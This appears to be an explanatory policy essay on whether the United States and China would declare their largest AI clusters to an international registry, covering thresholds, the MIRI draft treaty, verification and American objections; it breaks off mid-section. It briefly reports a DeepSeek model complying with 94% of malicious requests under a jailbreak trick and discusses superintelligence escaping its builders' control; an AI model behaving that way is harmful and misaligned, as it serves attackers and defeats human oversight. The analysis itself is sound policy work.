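# Whether the United States and China would declare their largest AI clusters to an international body

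## What a declaration would contain and where matters stand

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run or one service, usually in one data center or campus. Companies use these clusters to train their strongest AI models and then run them for users. The United States and China hold most of the relevant hardware. Several proposed agreements on AI would require states to report their largest clusters to an international body, somewhat as they report nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As of early December 2026, no treaty requires this, no international body keeps a list of clusters, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to supply such a list.

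A declaration here is a formal statement by a state to another state or an international body about the clusters on its territory or under its control. A registry is the international body's record of declarations. Verification is how one party checks that another's declaration is true and complete. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, to mean any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement.

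### Why proposals count chips and not models

These proposals count hardware, even though the dangers they are meant to address come from models, because models are harder to track and assess. A model is a file that its owner can copy and move without leaving much trace, and nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but limit computation because it is the proxy they have.

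Chips are easier to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the properties that make computing power attractive to regulators: outsiders can detect it, governments can deny access to it, and anyone can measure it in operations. Few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Chips also use a lot of electricity. A cluster with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the field uses as a standard for comparison, draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

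Chip count has two weaknesses as a proxy. It becomes less reliable over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a cluster could do what once required a cluster 27 times its size. Chip count also doesn't show what a cluster is used for. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI computing power already went to running finished models, so a very large cluster may never have trained a model.

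### Four acts that are easy to confuse

A government can publish figures about its clusters without a partner. It chooses which figures to publish, everyone sees them at once, and it can stop the following year.

Exchanging figures with one rival differs from declaring them to an international body, because each side gets data in return and the two can keep it from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under START I, their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty describes a similar exchange as an early step toward a binding agreement. Washington and Beijing would periodically tell each other about the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems.

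Declaring clusters to an international body adds a third party with its own staff and registry. How much difference this makes depends on who controls the body. Under the MIRI draft treaty, states would declare clusters to a Coalition Technical Body. That body answers to a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and the treaty's parties monitor the declared chips themselves, so each country would in effect be declaring its clusters to its rival.

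Other states can rely on a declaration only if inspectors are let in to check it, and even then only in part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, separates checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. Counting the chips in a declared building helps with the first task but reveals nothing about a building that the state left off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if nobody can find hidden facilities, a control regime covers only the computing power that states choose to show.

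States do not all perform these acts in the same order. START I combined a bilateral data exchange with hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and left verification to the two parties. Willingness to perform one act is also weak evidence of willingness to perform the next. A government that publishes a national total has not shown that it would disclose addresses, much less admit inspectors.

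Before a state can declare privately owned clusters to anyone else, it needs a domestic reporting rule or another way of finding out about them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report very large clusters to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Where to draw the line

Any declaration scheme must set the size above which clusters have to be declared, and existing proposals differ greatly. The table compares four hardware thresholds. H100-equivalents measure the computing power of different AI chips by the number of H100s that would match it. The last column uses the MIRI draft's rating for one H100, 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from two 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others and *Keep the Future Human*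 by Anthony Aguirre.

| Scheme | Threshold | What applies above it | Rough size in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and monitoring | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second | License | 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations per second | License | 1,000 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | Company report to the US government | 100,000 |

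The lowest line would catch a university laboratory with good funding. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system crosses it, as do three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the draft's limits on training, which it expresses in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

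The draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic (twice as fast as 16-bit) at half their peak speed would reach the first threshold in 7.3 days and the second in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the 16-H100 limit could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect almost no private individuals.

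A much larger number circulates in diplomatic discussion. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has suggested defining frontier AI systems by a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, together with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, reports that South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use markers near the bottom of that band.

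The figure of 16 H100-equivalents measures how fast a cluster can calculate, while the band measures the total calculation used to train one model, so 16 and 10²⁶ are not strict and lenient versions of the same rule. The formula above connects them only for a given training time. On 16 H100s, under the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200 years. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 13,000 H100s, and for 10²⁷ FLOP roughly 130,000. With 180 days, both numbers halve.

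Under a training-run rule, a company that uses 100,000 chips only to answer users' questions has nothing to report, but a hardware rule covers that cluster once it exceeds the threshold, even if it is idle. A duty to declare clusters therefore needs a threshold measured in hardware, and the FLOP band can at most help negotiators decide how high to set it.

Power capacity is the other candidate for the threshold. Electricity companies already meter it, and satellite detection starts to become reliable at about 10 megawatts. But a power threshold would not distinguish AI clusters from other heavy users of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mining sites identified by the US Energy Information Administration, with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them. Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity, so under a fixed power threshold, clusters with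 more and more computing capacity could go undeclared.

Whichever unit negotiators pick, they also have to define what counts as one cluster. Executive Order 14110 required networking above 100 gigabits per second within a single data center, so a cluster split between two sites could have fallen outside its definition. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same task. This broader definition would help cover training spread over distant data centers, which Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to do with little loss of efficiency.

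Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold is harder to check. They think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. As an alternative, they sketch a staged duty under which states would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following thirty days. The staged version is more useful for considering what the two governments might accept, because states would first declare the sites that are hardest to hide.

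### What the form would ask, and who would read it

Executive Order 14110 required reports of only each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The MIRI draft would require the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in covered clusters, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Other schemes might add the owner or the power capacity. A state could also declare much less, giving only national totals (an aggregate declaration) instead of an entry for each cluster (a site-level declaration).

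More detail makes a declaration easier to check. With an address, a satellite analyst knows where to look, and serial numbers would stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. But security services would be most reluctant to share these same details. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

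Confidentiality can ease the tradeoff but not remove it. Negotiators could make a registry public, open it to all member states, restrict it to the body's staff, or classify the data but share them with the other side, as under START I. The START I approach would keep the data from terrorists and commercial competitors, but not from the rival government, whose access matters most to Washington and Beijing.

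Declarations would also go out of date as chips move and clusters grow. The MIRI draft would require each state to file its first register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Yearly filing would be less work, but the registry could be inaccurate for months at a time.

### The position in December 2026

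Researchers largely agree on the idea of a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for controlling or verifying AI development and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. According to Ansari's survey, the eighth includes chip registries too. But governments have not adopted the idea. In April 2026, Ansari placed international proposals of this kind at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and found that domestic rules in the European Union and the United States had relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical check. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist.

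Washington and Beijing now talk about AI. In September 2026 they announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), discuss risks and benefits but do not mention computing power. In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, as given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention declaring clusters. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

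MIRI's researchers want a binding duty to declare the largest AI clusters, backed by inspections. The Trump administration has argued against international oversight of AI. China has spoken in favor of international institutions for AI but has not offered to open its own clusters to one. Many verification specialists would set this duty aside for now and build the tools for checking declarations, so that governments have them if they change their minds.

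Much of the disagreement comes down to questions on which there is at least some evidence:

- How much does each government already know about the other's clusters?
- What could a rival do with a declaration that it cannot do today?
- Would national totals be safer to give than a list of sites, and would they still be worth having?
- Would Congress, the companies that own the clusters, and voters accept a binding duty?
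- Have official or unofficial talks between the two countries brought one any closer?
- What do the United States and China already declare to international bodies, and on what terms?
- If neither would accept the duty now, what might change that, and which smaller steps could come first?

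## The case for a binding duty to declare

The strongest advocates of declaring AI clusters see a registry as a means to a larger goal. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers know how to build ASI safely, which might take decades. States would need to declare their clusters because nobody could enforce the halt without knowing where the chips are.

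The draft treaty exists in two versions. One is an appendix to the 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that ASI built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The two versions share most of their text but differ on who would run the monitoring body.

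### From catastrophic risk to a complete inventory

The argument has four premises:

1. Unrestrained AI development risks a catastrophe for everyone, including the country that gets to ASI first.
2. Neither the United States nor China will stop alone.
3. Neither will accept a limit unless it can check that the other is keeping to it.
4. Nobody can check a limit on training without a complete inventory of the chips that could break it.

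For the first premise, Scher and colleagues point to how developers make AI. Developers train a model by setting billions of numerical weights instead of writing its goals line by line, and nobody can tell from those weights how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Their argument doesn't require certainty, since governments already take strict precautions against nuclear industry accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

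The second premise depends on how close the competitors are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

On the third and fourth premises, they expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration. They also reject plans to track only newly made chips. New chips would soon outnumber old ones, but in their view the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

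The first premise is the most important, and the words about the country that gets there first are essential to it. Many officials could agree that advanced AI is dangerous in a rival's hands, but that belief is a reason to race. A government gains from a halt that also binds itself only if ASI would probably escape the control of whoever built it. Scher and colleagues note that people might support a halt for other reasons, including mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states. Those worries could justify some kind of registry, but they are a weaker basis for banning training that both countries' companies already do.

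The first premise also determines how complete the inventory has to be. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. With a limit this low, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run in 12 days. If governments feared only much larger runs and set the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years. Inspectors could then concentrate on clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which are far easier to find. A government that is only moderately worried about ASI might therefore agree to declare its largest sites but see no reason to account for every small one.

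Even a complete inventory would not be enough to maintain the halt, because training keeps getting more efficient. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable.

### How the duty would work

Each government would first order owners in its own country to report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, then check the reports against several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. It could also buy up small holdings of chips, run sting operations against smugglers and interview the technicians who install cooling equipment. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, provided nobody networked them together or moved them to avoid monitoring.

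Other governments would then need to verify that the register was complete. They could use satellites, spot checks of sales data and reports from whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum. Smuggling makes this harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

They set a target date for registering clusters of each size. The dates roughly match the time in which an undeclared cluster of that size could complete a banned run:

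| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last target conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring all covered clusters. Scher and colleagues say that their numbers are guesses for negotiators to revise, and this deadline seems to need revising.

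After finding the chips, governments would consolidate them. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay in place once they had monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would still own their chips but would have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation would make the chips easier to inspect and, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, easier to destroy if a party persisted in violating the treaty.

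The monitoring body would receive much more than the register. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, and tracking of new chips would start at the factory. For each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the body would get the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, copies of the model from different stages of training.

The two versions differ most over who would see this information. In the web version, the monitoring body is an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. ISIA would keep what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In Scher and colleagues' version, the Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese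 governments.

Owners' use of the chips would be monitored continuously, by methods including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared computations to check that the results match. In the version by Scher and colleagues, no training run above 10²² FLOP could start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Military and intelligence data centers could get less intrusive checks, but not an exemption.

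If one party suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days and then request a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or order the state to give up hardware.

In the web version, a majority of the council could approve an inspection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, and apparently also a finding against itself. Even so, any party with credible evidence of a project to build ASI could take what the draft calls protective actions, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the hardware, and the council would review them afterward. Scher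 and colleagues describe force as a last resort. Parties would promise not to retaliate against justified protective actions, but that promise would be hardest to keep when it was needed.

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

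### Inspectors in place of finished technology

Advocates of the treaty argue that governments can commit before better verification tools exist, because inspectors can do much of the checking in the meantime. Chips might eventually report their own location and use. If Anyone Builds It cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others that ideal mechanisms of this kind, secure enough to deter a competent state from covert tampering, would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate, it reports no known significant progress and still gives two to five more years as the best guess. Software updates for existing chips would not be enough in the meantime, because owners could decline to install them.

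Inspectors on site can already count chips, seal equipment, watch cables and limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running one, so a company with slow connections could go on serving its users but not train a new model. Where inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule lets the treaty work before the monitoring technology is finished, because if the tools are poor, the owner's chips sit idle and other states don't have to accept the uncertainty.

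There are precedents for such close supervision. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. Scher and colleagues think these precedents show that states can carry out such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI.

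The missile example shows why that caution is needed. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile without going inside the factory. At a data center, they would need to know which computations the chips are running, and power and traffic readings at the perimeter give only clues. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would probably need access to the inside. They also think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as AI research. More than a year ago, in August 2025, they judged that models were not yet capable enough for this difficulty to matter much, but they warned that verification could become impossible if capabilities kept advancing.

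### Whether the proposal assumes the fear it needs

Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They also write that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, imposing losses on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information through verification. They expect leaders to accept these drawbacks once they understand the danger. As a sign of wider concern, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. They want a treaty text ready because the chance to use it may come suddenly.

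This makes the proposal arguably circular. The treaty could work if Washington and Beijing both believed that ASI threatened them whoever built it, but then most of the political difficulty would already be gone, and the draft contains little that would persuade them. Evidence from the companies is also discouraging. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, yet Anthropic continues to develop frontier AI. They explain such behavior as a collective action problem, in which each developer expects the others to go on if it stops. That explanation is plausible, and a treaty could solve the problem it describes, but it also means that alarm alone doesn't produce a halt, even among people who have estimated the risk.

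Their main reply is that governments could begin with less. They sketch a path that starts with a joint US–Chinese declaration and limited disclosures. The second stage is the annual, confidential bilateral exchange of hardware data, including the locations and capacities of data centers. The two governments would negotiate a ban on large training runs only in the third stage. Site-level disclosure would come before any limit, and its immediate purpose would be to keep either side from mistaking rapid progress in AI for preparation for an attack. A government could want that without expecting human extinction. The staged path therefore answers the circularity charge better than the full treaty does, although it also removes the strongest reason for demanding a complete inventory.

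Supporters of the treaty disagree about gradual steps. If Anyone Builds It advises against measures that let AI research continue for now, on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

MIRI has also answered the objection that countries outside the treaty would overtake those inside it. It argues that a coalition controlling the chip supply could deny outsiders new chips, let their existing ones wear out and attract them with access to supervised computing. That is a reasonable answer for most countries, because so few companies can make advanced chips. But it doesn't help with the United States and China, because the coalition has this power only if they and their close partners are already members.

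### Whether Beijing could deliver an accurate register

A different criticism comes from the study of China's political economy. Even if China's leaders signed in good faith, their register would depend on reports from local officials and companies with reasons to withhold information. Local officials advance their careers through growth and investment, and data centers bring both. During the air pollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Reporting improved after Beijing sent in central inspection teams that bypassed the local governments. Officials with a prized AI company in their province could similarly protect it by under-reporting its clusters.

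The problem is most serious for *A Narrow Path*, which relies on national regulators with a good deal of political independence. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and their enforcement tends to follow its current priorities. The draft by Scher and colleagues depends less on such regulators because foreign inspectors would check the domestic count. The IAEA inspects China's civil nuclear industry alongside agencies within Party-led ministries, which suggests that foreign inspection can work without independent regulators. A treaty could also require central inspection teams, and could present foreign training and equipment as technical assistance so that local officials had less reason to resist.

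China's leaders might also decide to leave the treaty later. As long as the country depends on foreign chips and equipment, staying in protects its access to them. If it learned to make enough advanced chips itself, it would have less to lose by leaving. The draft would make self-sufficiency harder by banning research that improves AI chip manufacturing and by requiring both Washington and Beijing to consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. But those rules would also preserve China's current disadvantage in chipmaking and give the United States a veto over one way of overcoming it, which gives Beijing a reason not to sign.

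## The American case against international oversight

The Trump administration would also have reasons not to sign. Its officials have said for more than a year that they reject global governance of AI, and parts of their reasoning have support well outside the administration. Americans who oppose a binding duty to declare clusters argue that no foreign body should supervise American companies, that the leading country gains least from limits or transparency, and that China would not report truthfully. These arguments don't all apply to the same kinds of declaration, and two of them are in tension.

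### What the administration has said

The US administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that too many international bodies, including the United Nations and the G20, had promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or standards that Chinese companies had tried to shape. The plan called for American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for rules that favor innovation and to counter authoritarian influence. It did not propose leaving them.

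The same plan calls for agencies to explore using location features on advanced chips to confirm that none are in "countries of concern", to watch more closely for chips diverted to other buyers, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The administration thus wanted much of the information a registry would hold about other countries, but it wanted to gather that information itself.

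In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress, according to a UN transcript, and so dismissed the first premise of the case for a treaty. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as alone in pushing back that week and as seemingly skeptical even of voluntary compacts. The news site Axios (2025) concluded that Washington might stay out of any future global agreement on AI disasters.

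Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades, and said AI governance "must be local". But the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which Brookings (2026) takes as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation.

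At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump called AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence", almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) says he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. A longer quotation, in Turkish, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) supports the second version. One group of reporters probably misheard him. The difference matters because "robust" regulation would include strict American laws, while "globalist" applies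 only to rules from abroad.

### Two exceptions

On September 23, 2025, a day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. He promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The title of Lucas Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) indicates that he saw a political opening in the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is more skeptical, though it notes that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification mechanisms for the convention.

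The promise is some evidence that the administration does not object to all international verification. But it is weak evidence about AI clusters, because inspectors would use AI to examine other countries' biological work rather than inspect AI itself. It was also only a promise, and the working group that members of the Biological Weapons Convention already had on strengthening the treaty was still meeting in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

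The other, less noticed exception is Pax Silica, a nonbinding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that the State Department launched in December 2025. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The department has sought bidders to build a platform that would record the provenance of chips and AI equipment and connect to the tracking systems of customs offices, ports and shippers, starting with a pilot in Panama. So the administration is willing to share data about AI hardware across borders when Washington runs the arrangement and China is outside it.

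### Sovereignty

Kratsios argues that AI policy should serve the needs of particular people, and so should be made close to them. Voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not the staff of an international agency. He adds that centralized control, even in the name of safety, makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

This argument is strong against the MIRI draft treaty. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a Chinese inspector could block a training run in Texas by withholding a signature, and everything the monitoring body received would go to Beijing. Few American officials of either party would find those terms easy to defend.

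The argument is weaker against a registry alone, because a body can hold data about companies without having any power over them. The UN's scientific panel on AI published the American and Chinese shares of the world's largest AI supercomputers in its first report, in July 2026. No American company had to change anything as a result. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought recommendations would politicize its evidence. The comparison is limited, however, because the panel consists of 40 experts who report findings, and no government had to declare anything to it.

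A defender of sovereignty could reply that a registry might not stay harmless. MIRI's gradual path begins with limited disclosures and leads to a ban on large training runs, so officials who oppose the ban have a reason to refuse the disclosures. Negotiators could write into the founding agreement that the body gains no new powers without each member's consent. That would protect the United States legally, but later administrations would still face pressure to consent.

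A duty to declare would bind the US government, which would have to get the information from private owners, and the administration has opposed compulsory reporting at home too. The Action Plan describes President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which contained the cluster reporting rule, as foreshadowing an "onerous regulatory regime". Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing and concerns models, not clusters. Even a registry with no powers would therefore probably require Washington to change its policy toward its own companies.

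Washington is less strict about other countries' sovereignty than about its own. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that, days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The administration can defend the rule as control over American products, but it still gives Washington a say over AI hardware on other countries' territory. A general principle of sovereignty can't explain why the United States should be exempt from the same treatment, and the wish to stay ahead is a better explanation.

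### Preserving the lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest public statement of the argument from advantage. Anthropic wrote it to support tighter export controls, not to oppose a registry, and has a commercial interest in those controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

The paper starts with computing power, which Anthropic considers the most important input to AI. America and its allies have a very large lead in it. By one estimate, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the best American models are only several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic says this lead is so small because Chinese companies smuggle in American chips, rent them in data centers abroad, and use fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them (distillation).

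Anthropic thinks Washington and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed off these routes. The lead would then tend to grow, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better training methods, and their models increasingly help to build the next ones.

Anthropic also argues that a long lead is good for safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country well ahead is freer to be careful and has more leverage in talks. Anthropic supports discussing safety with Chinese experts, but expects such talks to go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

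An official who accepts all this would consider any agreement in 2026 too early. A cap on training would restrict the United States more than China, because it has more chips, and would hold the American lead at a few months when it might otherwise have grown to two years. China might also demand looser export controls in return for signing.

Waiting makes sense if the United States expects its lead to grow, but if it expects China to catch up, it should negotiate while it is ahead. Anthropic itself warns that the chance to secure a long lead may soon pass. The record so far is ambiguous. After several years of export controls, the gap is huge in chips but small in models. The November rule on remote access is meant to close one of the routes Anthropic describes, but nobody can yet know how well it will work. If Washington waits and such measures fail, it will have given up its best bargaining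 position for nothing.

A longer American lead might also make China less willing to cooperate, because a country two years behind would have little desire to sign an agreement that kept it behind. Anthropic, by contrast, expects American leverage to draw China into cooperation.

Some people who want to preserve the American lead in AI would also accept mutual limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls so that the United States keeps the largest lead it can. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), he also wants talks with China to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

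The argument that the United States should protect its lead is stronger against limits than against declarations. Telling China where American clusters are would not give it any chips, though it might use the locations in other ways. In this respect the United States could gain more from transparency than China, because an honest Chinese list would show where smuggled chips had ended up, which American agencies are already trying to find out.

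The benefit to the United States would depend on what China had to list. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If states declared only the clusters on their own territory, the host countries would report those chips, and China's declaration would understate what its companies could do. American negotiators would want the duty to declare to also cover rented computing power.

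### Distrust

All of this assumes that China's list would be accurate, which there are good reasons to doubt. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. According to US government and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on chips that American companies are not allowed to sell in China. An honest declaration would expose such purchases and help Washington stop future ones. Beijing would therefore have a motive to leave out the clusters that American officials most want to know about, and it might also have trouble getting accurate reports from its own provinces.

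Other evidence Anthropic gives is less relevant. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they don't show whether the Chinese government would lie to an international body.

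Distrust is more damaging when one society is more open than the other. An American official who left a very large data center out of the country's declaration would have to worry that reporters, shareholders or local residents would reveal it, while a Chinese official would have less to fear from any of them. If nobody checked the declarations, the United States would probably end up disclosing more than China did.

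But distrust of China is a reason to insist on verification, and it justifies refusing a declaration only if verification is impossible. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other, but they exchanged data under START I and checked it. Even a false declaration can be useful, because American intelligence could compare it with what it already knew, and the omission of a known cluster would be evidence of bad faith. The comparison would not expose clusters that American intelligence had never found, and confronting Beijing about an omission could mean revealing how the United States had found the missing cluster.

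The sovereignty argument conflicts with the demand for verification. Americans would not believe a Chinese declaration unless inspectors checked it, and Beijing would hardly accept inspections unless foreign officials could enter American data centers too. Insisting on inspections in China while refusing them in the United States therefore rules out every design for an international registry. That leaves each government to check the other's figures with satellites, intercepted signals and other means of its own, which arms control specialists call national technical means.

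### The Brookings case for modest talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, also oppose a binding agreement, but for a different reason. They want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI risks but think there is too little trust for anything resembling arms control.

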